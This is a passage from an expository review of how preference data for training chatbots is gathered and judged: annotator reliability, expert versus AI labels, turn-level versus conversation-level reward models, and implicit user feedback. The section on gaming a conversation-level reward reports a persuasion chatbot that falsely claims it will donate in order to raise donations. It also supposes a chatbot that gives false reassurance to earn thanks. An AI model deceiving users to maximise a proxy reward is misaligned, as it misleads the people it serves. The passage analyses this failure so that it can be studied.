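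MultiPref identifies its 227 annotators, most of whom had reliabilities between 0.5 and 0.8. The lowest scores, below 0.4, belonged mainly to people who had judged too few pairs for a stable estimate, so those scores are weak evidence of how reliable these annotators were.

#### What produces the gain

Huang and colleagues tested the parts of RGPO separately, using Llama with DPO on MultiPref. They also tried a simpler filter based on annotators' reported confidence in each judgement.

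| Version | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 39.5% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Confidence filter | 38.7% | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| RGPO without reliability estimation | 39.0% | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| RGPO without weighting | 40.1% | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 40.7% | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain comes from the estimated labels. The weights add a little on top of them, but do nothing useful without them.

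The estimated labels could help simply because they remove contested pairs from training. RGPO classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under ordinary voting, so it trained on 19% fewer pairs (7,424 instead of 9,177). Training time also fell by 19%. A smaller dataset would shorten training whatever its quality, though the paper presents the reduction as greater efficiency from cleaner data.

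The confidence filter doesn't rule out this explanation, because it removed only 4% of the votes. A fairer control would discard as many pairs as RGPO does, choosing those with the closest votes. Without that control, we can't tell whether knowing which annotators are reliable adds much to knowing which pairs people disagree on.

The reported gain of 2.9 points on Arena-Hard may also be partly due to chance, because it comes from the best of six values of λ. Across the six, the win rate ranged from 44.3% to 46.6% with no clear trend, and averaged 45.3%. Every value beat plain DPO, so some improvement seems real.

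### When a minority taste counts as error

RGPO counts an annotator as reliable if their votes match the answers inferred from everyone's votes. It has no outside standard for a correct vote, so reliability here means agreement with the consensus.

Suppose most annotators like detailed replies and a consistent minority likes short ones. On pairs that differ mainly in length, the minority's votes rarely match the inferred answer, so their reliability falls. If it falls to 0.2 while the majority's is 0.8, the weight of a 3–2 vote for the detailed reply rises from 0.51 to 0.69, which makes the pair look less contested than it is. If the minority usually votes against the inferred answer, the first stage can treat their vote for a short reply as evidence for the detailed one.

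Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people's preferences differ, and describe the inferred answer as a statistical summary that isn't meant to impose one objectively correct reply, but DPO still trains on it as the single winner. In one of their examples, four annotators split evenly between two lists of tips for keeping food warm, and RGPO named reply A the winner. The votes give no evidence that the two people who preferred B were mistaken. Ordinary voting favours A in 60% of MultiPref pairs and B in only 28%, so the estimated share π can by itself tip an even split towards A.

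The benchmarks would not reveal the harm, since an AI judge gives one verdict per reply, and a single verdict cannot show that some users are now worse served. Distributional reward models at least preserve the disagreement among annotators. RGPO is better suited to questions with a checkable answer, where a vote against the consensus is more likely to be a mistake.

### Specialists, size or filtering in HelpSteer3-Preference

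NVIDIA selected annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference by their qualifications, rather than estimating their reliability afterwards, and then filtered out much of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues report that reward models trained on the data reached 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, around 10 points above the best published scores at the time. In both benchmarks, a model has to pick the better of two replies. RM-Bench includes subtle errors and varies the replies' length and formatting, while JudgeBench tests correctness in knowledge, reasoning, maths and code.

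The two scores come from different models, trained on different parts of the data. The table compares reward models that were all built from Llama 3.3 70B. The counts include items with an average rating of 0, which NVIDIA left out of training.

| Training data | Items | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| General, science and code | 32,413 | 79.9% | 73.7% |
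| All of HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| General | 18,638 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| Science | 4,918 | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| Code | 8,857 | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 | 77.3% | 68.6% |

A newer starting model accounts for part of the improvement. NVIDIA's previous reward model, built on Llama 3.1, scored 70.7% on RM-Bench and 66.9% on JudgeBench. Training Llama 3.3 on the older HelpSteer2-Preference data gave 77.3% and 68.6%.

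Dataset size accounts for little of the difference in scores. The full new dataset is more than four times as large as the old one, but a model trained on it scores only 1.2 points higher on RM-Bench and 0.3 points higher on JudgeBench. The best RM-Bench score came from training on one of the smaller subsets.

The evidence for using specialist annotators is mixed. A reward model trained on science graduates' labels scored slightly higher on RM-Bench than one trained on general annotators' labels, despite having about a quarter as many training items, but slightly lower on JudgeBench. A model trained on software engineers' labels got only 54.8% of JudgeBench's coding questions right, the same as one trained on HelpSteer2-Preference, which excludes coding prompts. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because they asked the engineers to consider comments and coding style, whereas JudgeBench scores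 are based only on correctness. The engineers may have followed their instructions correctly but produced labels unsuited to this benchmark.

Filtering can't easily explain an advantage over HelpSteer2-Preference, because NVIDIA filtered both datasets in much the same way. The ablations change which subsets go into training, but never who labelled an item or how strict the filter was. Separating the effect of annotator expertise from that of filtering would require specialists and general annotators to judge the same pairs, with a reward model trained on each group's labels before and after filtering.

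The multilingual model's lead on RM-Bench seems to come from its lower bias toward longer replies. When both replies were short, it and the English model each picked the correct one about 85% of the time. When the wrong reply was longer, the English model dropped to 60% and the multilingual one only to 78%. The multilingual labels had the lowest kappa of the four subsets, at 0.857, so the subset with the highest agreement did not produce the best reward model on this test.

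The reward model with the best RM-Bench score did not produce the best chatbot. Wang and colleagues used three reward models to train Llama 3.3 70B by reinforcement learning. The model scored 62.4% on Arena-Hard before this training, 87.0% with the English reward model, 80.7% with NVIDIA's previous one, and 69.8% with the multilingual one. The training prompts differed too, which may have put the multilingual version at a disadvantage. An AI judge biased towards long replies would also favour a chatbot trained with a reward model that has the same bias.

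#### Experts and general annotators on the same items

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) includes a small comparison in which highly trained internal annotators and people hired from the general public judged the same 209 pairs of replies, with ties allowed. The groups gave the same answer on 70% of pairs and opposite answers on only 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group preferred a reply and the other called a tie. Expertise may therefore affect whether annotators notice a difference more than which reply they prefer. The study didn't train a model on each group's labels, so it can't show how much the groups' disagreement would affect a trained model.

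### AI annotators and shared mistakes

AI annotators agree with each other more than people do. For *TaP*, a method for generating Chinese preference data, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) had three PhD students and six AI models judge 300 pairs of replies. The table shows the range of agreement between two annotators.

| Annotators compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two people | 77–80% |
| A person and an AI model | 74–90% |
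| Two AI models | 90–96% |

Two of the three students agreed with every AI model more often than with either of the other students. This supports using AI labels, which may be close to typical human opinion and have less random error. But the method gave the models an advantage. Each model scored both replies on four qualities, once with the replies in each order, and the researchers averaged the scores, while each student made one overall choice. Averaging removes some random variation, so the students might have agreed with each other more often if they had judged the same way.

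High agreement between AI annotators doesn't establish that their labels are valid. If three AI models always choose the longer reply, and the longer reply is better in 75% of pairs, they agree every time but a quarter of their labels are wrong. If three people are each right 85% of the time and make independent mistakes, any two of them agree on only 74.5% of pairs, yet their majority vote is right on about 94%. Adding a fourth AI model with the same habit wouldn't change the labels, because voting can only correct mistakes that annotators don't share.

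AI models may make the same mistakes because they are trained on overlapping text, and some are trained on each other's output. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own replies and those of models trained to respond similarly.

Agreement with human experts is a better test, but the result depends on which items are chosen. Yan and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched their experts on 64% of pairs, and they set this beside the 70% match between experts and general annotators. The two figures aren't comparable, since the researchers chose the 85 pairs for GPT-4 mainly because the experts and general annotators disagreed on them. GPT-4 matched the general annotators on only 44% of those pairs, so it was closer to the experts on disputed items.

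### Predicting where people will disagree

An AI annotator could still be useful on contested items if it recognised that people would disagree about them. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested whether models could do this by asking each one to estimate the percentage of annotators who would choose a given label. The five datasets covered hate speech, emotions and the chatbot preferences in HelpSteer2.

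The researchers compared DeepSeek-R1 models, trained to reason using checkable rewards, with ordinary chat models trained on human feedback and built from the same base models. The models ranged from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. On items where at least a third of annotators dissented from the majority, the R1 models came closer to the true split in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons. On randomly chosen items, the R1 models were closer to the human percentages in 62% of comparisons but predicted the majority's choice better in only 36%.

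Asking the ordinary chat models to reason in writing before answering improved their estimates on disputed items in 70% of comparisons, so reasoning itself was not the problem. The researchers read 40 cases in which the two types of model differed. In these, the R1 models usually reasoned as if everyone would apply the guidelines the same way, while the chat models took people's different backgrounds into account. Training on problems with one right answer may encourage the R1 models' approach. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer reasoning models might do better.

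None of the models predicted disputed preferences well. The lowest average error on the HelpSteer2 items was 18 percentage points. Always answering "50%" would have given an error of at most 17 points, because the researchers selected items on which the minority made up between a third and a half. The models were evidently overconfident that one reply would win.

Variation between an AI annotator's repeated answers is a poor substitute for variation between people. Ni and colleagues also asked the same model for the most likely human label ten times and used the spread of its answers to estimate human disagreement. In 98% of comparisons on disputed items, this was less accurate than asking the model for a percentage.

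### Dividing the work between people and AI

The strongest evidence that people still add something comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which combined human and AI labelling. The researchers collected 40 million existing preference pairs and kept 26 million after checking. People first verified a small set of labels. The researchers then trained a reward model, found the verified pairs it got wrong, and searched the unchecked data for similar ones. AI models labelled those, using comparable human-verified pairs as examples. After eight rounds, the researchers extended the checking to the remaining data without further human work.

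Their 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 92.8% on RM-Bench and 80.0% on JudgeBench, well above the much larger HelpSteer3-Preference models. Quantity alone did not produce these scores, since adding 12 million unchecked pairs in an early version of the project failed to improve on the initial reward model.

Liu and colleagues also compared ways of checking the same pool of pairs in the first round. Filtering the pairs by combining repeated answers from several AI models raised the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Showing the AI models similar human-verified pairs raised the score by 0.9 points over AI labelling without them.

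A further test separated people's judgement from the help they received. The same annotators checked three comparable sets of pairs under different conditions.

| What annotators had | Gain in average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two replies | 0.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on the task and what a good reply needs | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and strict checking rules | 3.2 |

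The first gain could be chance, because reward models trained on the three sets before checking already differed by up to 0.6 points. The last gain is much too large to be chance. An annotator who looks up a fact or has an assistant run the code can check a response against something other than their own judgment, which extra votes alone would not allow. NVIDIA, by contrast, let its annotators search the web but prohibited AI tools. "Human against AI" is also a misleading description of the choice, since the most useful human labels here relied on AI help.

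Annotators followed written criteria for each pair instead of their own taste, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may miss minority preferences, a risk the method shares with RGPO. Reversing the labels of discarded pairs and adding the pairs back raised the scores further, to 96.0% on RM-Bench and 83.4% on JudgeBench. Many of the original labels were probably wrong by the benchmarks' standards, but the researchers did not check them closely, and some may have recorded legitimate preferences.

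*RLTHF* (2025) describes a similar shortcut. It uses a reward model trained on AI labels to find the pairs whose labels look least accurate, and sends many of them to people. It reverses the most suspicious labels, which directly contradict the patterns the reward model has learned, without a human check. This saves money if those labels are mistakes. But if the AI labels share a bias, the reward model will have learned it, and the labels that contradict that bias may be correct.

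Developers could instead use human labels where AI labels misrepresent particular groups. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) does this by using people's labels for selected comparisons and AI-estimated probabilities for the rest, then training with DPO on both. It evaluates the allocation by how well the trained model serves personas with different preferences, so a label that gets one group's preference wrong counts against the allocation even if it matches the majority's choice.

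## Judging one turn and judging a whole conversation

Most of the labels described so far are judgements of a single turn, so they don't measure how a reply affects the rest of the conversation. Developers can compare complete conversations instead, but this costs more and doesn't show which reply made one conversation better than the other.

### Two training targets

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *INTERMT*, a dataset of conversations in text and images, give a training loss for each kind of judgement. The turn-level loss is the ordinary reward-model loss, applied to two replies that follow the same history z:

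−log sigmoid( r(z, chosen reply) − r(z, rejected reply) ).

The conversation-level loss compares two complete conversations that share only the user's opening message x₁:

−log sigmoid( r(x₁, chosen conversation) − r(x₁, rejected conversation) ).

Everything after the opening can differ, including what the user writes.

The two losses can push a model in opposite directions. In the example of the baker's first message, reply Q is the chatbot's question about her kitchen and rising time, and reply T is the list of five general tips, one of which is to knead for longer. Suppose annotators who see only these two replies choose T 70% of the time. With enough labels like these, a reward model would score T above Q by log(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85.

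Suppose that after Q, the baker mentions her cold kitchen and working hours, and gets a schedule that suits both. After T, she kneads for longer, bakes another dense loaf and comes back to complain. If 80% of annotators who read both conversations prefer the one that began with Q, a conversation-level reward model would score it higher by log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39. Clarifying questions would become rarer with turn-level training but more common with conversation-level training.

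The annotators who chose T didn't necessarily misread anything, because a question only pays off if the user answers it. Suppose people would rate the conversation 9 out of 10 if the baker answers, 2 if she gives up, and 6 if she gets the tips instead. If p is the chance that she answers, asking is better on average when

9p + 2(1 − p) > 6,

which means that p must be above 57%. Annotators who see only the opening have to guess p.

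#### What each loss leaves out

A reward model can't learn from a turn-level loss whether a conversation has gone well so far. Both replies follow the same history, so adding any number c(z) to both scores leaves their difference unchanged, just as Z cancels in DPO. The reward model could give every reply that follows Q an extra 5 points without changing its loss. Scores for replies with different histories are therefore not comparable, so comparing two conversations by their total turn-level scores is an unreliable way to find the better one.

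A conversation-level loss does compare different histories, but each label contains less information about any one reply. If the conversation that began with Q also included a wrong oven temperature, training would reward the wrong temperature along with the good question. The reward model's input also includes the user's messages, so a closing "thanks, that worked" may predict the winner better than anything the chatbot wrote.

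### What common datasets record

Developers mostly have turn-level labels. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *MUSIC* that widely used preference datasets consist mainly of single-turn exchanges, and that the multi-turn pairs in these datasets often differ only in the final reply. Comparing two long conversations takes annotators much more time, since the differences may be small and spread over several turns.

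HelpSteer3-Preference, which reports such high agreement after filtering, also asks annotators only about the last reply. Other models rewrote part of the conversation before that reply. If the user's messages were left unchanged, some may respond to an answer that is no longer there. For example, if a model replaced the chatbot's question about the kitchen with five tips, the baker's next message, "17 °C, and about four hours", would make little sense.

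Labels on the last reply can still teach a model to use the conversation history, as when an annotator rejects the ten o'clock step because the baker is at work then. But both candidates follow the same earlier replies, so the label gives those replies neither credit nor blame. It can't teach a model when to ask a question, or that advice from the first turn caused the trouble in the third.

Labelling every turn doesn't fully solve this problem, because the conversation continues only from the reply the annotator chose. If the annotator prefers the tips, nobody finds out how the baker would have answered the question.

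### Human labels at both levels

InterMT has human labels for both single turns and whole conversations. Its 15,604 opening questions come mostly from public image datasets and the web. AI models wrote the rest of each conversation, including the user's follow-up messages, and used software tools to create, edit or find images. At each turn, the researchers typically kept one to three follow-up questions and two to four answers to each, so every opening question grew into a tree of alternative conversations. After filtering, they had 52,600 conversations, of which 42% had at least five turns.

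Thirty full-time annotators scored and compared individual turns, then did the same for whole conversations. They scored most criteria from 0 to 3. This produced 32,459 sets of preference annotations. The table shows how often annotators agreed, and how often they agreed on three of the criteria when they also wrote feedback.

| Level | Criterion | What annotators assess | Agreement | With written feedback |
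|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | Image-text consistency | Whether the text matches the images in this turn | 82.8% | 87.2% |
| Turn | Visual quality | Whether images look natural and undistorted | 84.1% | 85.8% |
| Turn | Contextual coherence | Whether the reply follows from earlier turns | 85.9% | – |
| Turn | Text quality | Whether the text is clear and correct | 86.3% | – |
| Conversation | Context awareness | Whether the model remembers earlier turns | 82.1% | – |
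| Conversation | Helpfulness and completeness | Whether the user gets everything they asked for | 81.4% | – |
| Conversation | Crucial steps | Whether the necessary steps come in the right order | 83.7% | 88.3% |
| Conversation | Image-text consistency | Whether text and images match throughout | 80.6% | – |
| Conversation | Style coherence | Whether images keep the same style and subjects | 83.2% | – |

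Agreement averages 84.8% for turn-level criteria and 82.2% for conversation-level criteria. The gap is small, and the paper gives a margin of 2 to 3.5 points for each figure without feedback.

The written feedback consisted of a reason for the score, a critique and a suggested improvement. Chen and colleagues write that it raised agreement by 5 to 10 percentage points, but their figures show increases of only 4.6, 4.4 and 1.7 points. Writing may have made annotators more careful. Reviewers may also have used the comments to make scores more consistent, since they sent inconsistent annotations back to be redone.

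The high agreement doesn't establish that whole conversations are almost as easy to judge as single turns. Annotators could withdraw highly subjective tasks, such as creative writing, which removes many disagreements about taste. For style coherence, the guidelines require the top score whenever only one turn includes an image, so annotators who follow them automatically agree on those items.

The percentages also include agreement by chance, which may be large. When the researchers tested AI models as judges, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the same text-quality score as people 83% of the time, but its scores correlated with theirs at only 0.17. This could happen if both people and the model gave most replies the same score. Much of the annotators' 86.3% agreement on text quality may have the same cause.

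#### AI judges on turns and conversations

Chen and colleagues conclude that AI judges assess single turns more accurately than whole conversations. The six models they tested, all from 2024 or 2025, matched human scores on 61–67% of turn-level judgements and 51–57% of conversation-level ones.

One criterion, image-text consistency across the conversation, accounts for most of that gap. The models matched people on it only 5–30% of the time. Without it, GPT-4.1's conversation-level figure rises from 53% to 64%, almost the same as its 65% for single turns. The models agreed with people 50–54% of the time when picking the better of two turns, and 51–55% of the time when picking the better of two conversations. Guessing would give 50%, so these models were poor substitutes for annotators at either level.

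### Comparing the two kinds of reward model

Chen and colleagues trained reward models on InterMT's turn-level and conversation-level labels, starting from image-capable versions of Qwen 2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They split the data so that no opening question appeared in both the training and test sets.

The researchers report that modelling turn-level preferences captured human judgements better than modelling conversation-level preferences directly. Each kind of model could also predict the other kind of label to some extent, but the models trained on whole conversations did this better. The researchers suggest that preferences about whole conversations are more stable because they reflect what the user wants overall, while turn-level preferences depend more on the moment.

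A simpler explanation is that turn-level labels are easier to predict, because two replies to the same message differ only in that reply, while two conversations can differ in every message after the opening. This would explain why turn-level models look better on their own labels and why transfer to turn-level labels is easier. The test measures how well reward models predict labels, so it can't show which labels would produce a better chatbot. A reward model could predict turn-level choices perfectly and still give the baker's clarifying question a low score.

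InterMT's annotation process may also have made the two levels look more alike than they are. Annotators scored the individual turns before judging the conversation, and probably carried some of those scores over. The follow-up messages came from AI models told to be curious and thoughtful, whereas real users may abandon a conversation that annoys them.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained models on the first k turns and tested them on later ones. Adding training turns improved predictions of later preferences, even when the amounts of data and computation were held equal. But the benefit shrank as the test turns moved further from the training turns. They repeated the experiments with different amounts of data to check whether these patterns held. They call the pattern a scaling law, though they found only that more training turns help and that distant turns are harder to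 predict.

### Whether annotators can foresee the outcome

A developer can train on single replies but choose which reply to prefer by how the conversation later turned out. In *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) did this for two kinds of chatbot, one that gave emotional support and one that tried to persuade people to donate up to $2 to charity.

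A language model played the user, based on a description of a person's problems or personality. At each chosen point in a conversation, the chatbot wrote three possible replies. A search program continued the conversations and credited each reply with the successes that followed it. If 6 of 10 conversations continuing from reply A succeeded and 3 of 10 from reply B, A would become the preferred reply. For emotional support, success meant that the simulated user had no negative thoughts or feelings left to express. For persuasion, it depended on the size of the promised donation.

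The researchers also trained a reward model on these pairs and used it to label further replies. They asked two people to judge 160 pairs from the combined dataset for each task, with ties allowed. Agreement among the two judges' labels and the dataset's, measured by kappa, was 0.67 for emotional support and 0.59 for persuasion. When a judge's label differed from the dataset's, the judge had often chosen a tie.

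Wang and colleagues suggest that the annotators saw no difference because they couldn't anticipate what would happen next. In one example, a student who has lost interest in studying mentions that they enjoy drawing. The preferred reply in the dataset asks about a happy moment while drawing, and the other suggests that the student schedule some time to draw. Both are reasonable, and an annotator has little basis for predicting which will lead the student to say more.

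The ties fit this explanation but don't prove it. The two replies may be equally good, and the dataset's preference may reflect chance in a limited number of simulated conversations. The simulated user may also react to things that real people would ignore. The paper doesn't report how many disagreements were ties, and its kappa doesn't separate agreement between the two people from their agreement with the dataset.

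Researchers could test annotators' foresight by asking them which of two replies will lead to a better conversation, then having real users continue from each. They could also show the continuations to annotators who had called a tie. If those annotators then agreed on a winner, not having seen the continuations would explain the tie. Researchers could also use users' follow-up messages to measure outcomes without a simulator, although these messages are often hard to interpret.

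Training on the outcome-based labels had a large effect in simulation. Over 128 conversations per model, DPO raised the success rate for emotional support from 64% to 80% and the average donation from $0.58 to $1.29, without making conversations longer. The evidence from real users is much weaker. Over a week, five people used one of two emotional-support models whenever they wanted, and rated the new model 7.4 out of 10 for supportiveness and the old one 7.0. With only 19 conversations, the difference could easily be due to chance.

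### Gaming a conversation-level reward

Judging replies by their outcome can reward behaviour that an annotator would reject. In one of the persuasion examples from Wang and colleagues, the preferred reply has the chatbot say, "I think I will donate $2", before asking the user to do the same. The rejected reply is "You're welcome!" The chatbot has no money to donate. Its claim may well increase donations, which is all the reward measures, but someone judging that reply for honesty could see at once that the claim is false.

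Reinforcement learning over several turns doesn't by itself prevent this kind of gaming. The model takes later rewards into account, but the reward is still a proxy for what people want. A longer conversation also gives the model more chances to raise its score, because its replies influence the user's messages. If a reward model scores conversations higher when they end in thanks, a chatbot could score well by reassuring the baker that her next loaf will be fine. She would thank it before baking and never return to report the result.

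Turn-level rewards can be gamed in a different way. Chen and colleagues warn that a model may maximise its score on each turn at the expense of the whole conversation. For example, a chatbot that always offers one more useful tip could win every comparison without ever helping the baker decide what to do. Adding up the turn-level scores wouldn't fix this, since longer conversations could then earn higher totals.

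Using both kinds of judgement would make some of these failures easier to catch. Developers could reward a good outcome while checking each reply for false claims or pressure on the user. The check would need its own standard, because with a single score, a large enough donation would outweigh a lie.

### Contrasts spread over several turns

Li and colleagues created conversation-level preference pairs without annotators. Their method, MUSIC, takes the beginning of a conversation from an existing dataset and continues it in two versions for up to five turns. Gemini 1.5 Pro writes both the user's and the assistant's turns.

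The assistant answers the user normally in the preferred version, but in the rejected version it invents a related but different request at every turn and answers that instead. The invented request doesn't appear in the conversation, so the reply looks competent but doesn't address what the user asked. If the baker asked about dense loaves, for example, the assistant might explain how to get a crisper crust.

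The researchers added 31,000 of these pairs to about 73,000 from Skywork's public preference data and trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B. The table shows its accuracy on RewardBench, which mainly tests comparisons of single replies.

| RewardBench category | Original data | With MUSIC |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 91.9% | 91.6% |
| Difficult chat | 83.8% | 85.1% |
| Safety | 88.4% | 89.7% |
| Reasoning | 78.6% | 82.5% |
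| Overall | 85.7% | 87.2% |

To test the reward model on conversations, Li and colleagues had a chatbot write two, four or eight candidate replies at each of three turns. The reward model picked one, and a simulated user responded to it. Conversations guided by the MUSIC model beat those guided by the original reward model, and the lead generally grew with the number of candidates.

Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the training pairs, simulated the user in the test and chose the winners, and no person judged the conversations. The new reward model may therefore have partly learned to favor the kinds of responses Gemini tends to choose. Li and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users and AI judges may not reflect human preferences, and they suggest adding human evaluation.

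Extra variety in the data could also explain some of the gain. Both reward models trained for 2,500 steps of 64 pairs, or 160,000 pairs each. That is about 2.2 passes through the original data but only 1.5 through the larger dataset, so the model trained on the original data had more opportunity to memorise its pairs. A fairer control would add 31,000 new single-turn pairs. This control is especially important because single-turn reasoning improved greatly, although MUSIC wasn't designed to improve it.

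The pairs also don't include the conflict in the baker example. Every reply in the rejected version is meant to be worse than a normal answer, so an annotator could often identify the worse conversation from one turn. MUSIC can teach a reward model to notice repeated failures to answer the user. To teach it that asking the user a question may help later in the conversation, the dataset would need conversations in which the less impressive first reply leads to the better result.

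### Current models and earlier turns

*TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) measures how much earlier turns affect a model's answer to the same request. It adds related questions and answers before the single-turn requests in AlpacaEval, making conversations of up to eight user turns. The final request makes sense on its own, so a model can answer it with or without the earlier turns.

GPT-4.1 judged each model's answer against GPT-4's single-turn answer, using AlpacaEval's length correction. It also judged each model's answer in the conversation against that model's own single-turn answer. In this second comparison, a 50% win rate means the earlier turns made no difference on average.

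| Model | Win rate against GPT-4, with earlier turns | Win rate against GPT-4, single turn | Win rate against own single-turn answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 82.1% | 83.5% | 47.6% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 83.5% | 88.5% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 68.2% | 68.0% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% | 83.4% | 42.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 67.7% | 69.6% | 48.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 48.9% | 49.7% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.3% | 27.7% | 36.5% |
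| Olmo 3.1 32B | 52.4% | 60.1% | 34.0% |

Most models did worse when the request came after other turns, though the size of the drop varied widely. GPT-5.2 scored 47.6% and GPT-5 Chat scored 40.2%. If the benchmark uses all 805 AlpacaEval requests, chance alone could move an unaffected model about 3.5 points either side of 50%, so GPT-5 Chat's score is clear evidence of a problem but GPT-5.2's is not. Olmo 3.1, an open model whose published training data is mostly single-turn, did worst against its own answers.

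The two measures sometimes give different results. GPT-5 Nano performed equally well against GPT-4 in both settings, but its multi-turn answers won only 41.1% of comparisons with its own single-turn answers. Length may explain this, because the researchers corrected for it only in the comparison with GPT-4. A model may sensibly give a shorter answer after discussing related questions, and an AI judge that scores detailed answers higher would penalize that answer.

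These results cover fairly short conversations, with at most about 4,700 tokens, and newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2. The results also don't show how well a model uses what it has been told. A model that ignored the earlier turns entirely could score 50% against its own answers, but it would fail to help the baker, whose schedule appears only in the history.

#### Training with longer histories

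Graf and colleagues also tested whether multi-turn training data reduces the drop. They had GPT-4.1 write paraphrases or related questions to place before existing single-turn prompts. For preference training, a stronger model wrote the preferred reply to the final prompt and a weaker one wrote the rejected reply. They also created conversations by self-talk, in which a language model plays the user and responds to the previous answer.

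The table shows results for Olmo 3 7B. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and MMLU tests knowledge.

| Training | Against GPT-4, with earlier turns | Against GPT-4, single turn | Against own single-turn answer | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, original | 10.0% | 23.9% | 30.1% | 81.3% | 66.7% |
| Further fine-tuning on 10,000 conversations | 24.1% | 25.1% | 42.9% | 76.7% | 61.4% |
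| DPO, no multi-turn data | 37.4% | 42.8% | 35.0% | 82.6% | 68.0% |
| DPO, 10,000 conversations added | 39.1% | 43.8% | 41.2% | 81.5% | 68.3% |
| DPO, 20,000 added, including self-talk | 43.4% | 44.7% | 44.2% | 82.8% | 68.0% |

Fine-tuning on 10,000 conversations more than doubled the win rate against GPT-4 when earlier turns were included, but it lowered instruction-following and knowledge scores by about 5 points each. DPO avoided most of that drop. Adding 20,000 conversations narrowed the gap between the two settings from 5.4 points to 1.3. The effect was less consistent with less data, since a mixture of 10,000 conversations that included self-talk widened the gap slightly, to 6.2 points.

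The gains didn't require conversation-level labels. The two replies in each preference pair still follow the same history, so DPO uses the turn-level loss. The added history seems to make the model less likely to lose track of a request made late in a conversation. In some of the successful runs, multi-turn data made up less than 5% of the preference data.

This is an easy remedy for one weakness, but it doesn't teach a model to plan a conversation. In the conversations built from paraphrases and related questions, GPT-4.1 wrote each user message without seeing the chatbot's replies, so no reply could change what the user said next, and a clarifying question would never get an answer.

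## Feedback that users leave in real conversations

Chatbot users judge replies without being paid, and they asked their questions because they wanted answers. Some of their feedback is explicit, such as a rating or a thumbs-up, but often the only sign of what a user thought is the next message. If the baker responds to reply B with "I'm at work at ten", the developer can tell without a rating that the schedule was wrong.

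Explicit feedback is scarce. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give any. Users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on only about 0.1% of replies, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

A thumbs-down or a complaint is about one reply, so researchers who want to train with DPO have to create a second reply to make a preference pair.

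### Five types of implied feedback

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, divide implied feedback into five types.

| Type | What the user does | What the baker might write |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Makes the same request in other words | "I meant, do I add starter or wait longer?" |
| Correction | Says the reply is wrong and how to fix it | "No, I'm at work at ten. Move the shaping to the evening." |
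| Objection without correction | Says only that the reply is wrong | "That's not right." |
| Request for clarification | Asks for something the reply should have included | "How will I know when it has risen enough?" |
| Praise | Thanks the chatbot or approves of the reply | "Thanks, that worked!" |

The first four types count as negative, although a request for clarification is ambiguous. The baker may have asked about rising because the reply left something out or because it interested her. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) counts relevant follow-up questions as positive, treating them as a sign of engagement. The same message could therefore lower a reply's score in one dataset and raise it in another.

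### How common feedback is

The closest study of how feedback develops over a conversation is Liu, Zhang and Choi's *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025). They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Seventy-five came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, collected on a site where people compare models, and 34 from WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations. Two of the researchers independently labelled about half the conversations. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on which of the five types it was, if any.

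More than half of the messages after the first contained feedback, and the share was highest late in the conversation. In LMSYS, 43 of 74 second messages contained feedback, as did 24 of 25 messages from the fifth onwards. In WildChat, the corresponding counts were 30 of 34 and 85 of 86.

These shares are probably too high for conversations in general. The LMSYS sample included only conversations in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback, which were 77 of the 223 they read. The WildChat sample was random but small, and almost half of its labelled messages came from the fifth turn or later.

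Studies that used AI classifiers on larger samples from WildChat found lower rates of feedback, but the rates vary widely. Peng and colleagues found feedback in 18% of follow-up messages. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 45% of follow-ups repeat a request, give feedback or express praise. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in 12.8% of conversations with more than one turn. Much of the variation probably comes from what each team counted as feedback. Praise is rare in all of these studies, at about 1% of messages in the first two.

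#### Finding feedback automatically

Labeling a million conversations by hand is impractical, so researchers use a language model to find the feedback. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini against their own labels. It found 69.2% of the feedback when given short excerpts, but only 35.9% when given whole conversations. Of the messages it flagged in whole conversations, 61.1% contained feedback.

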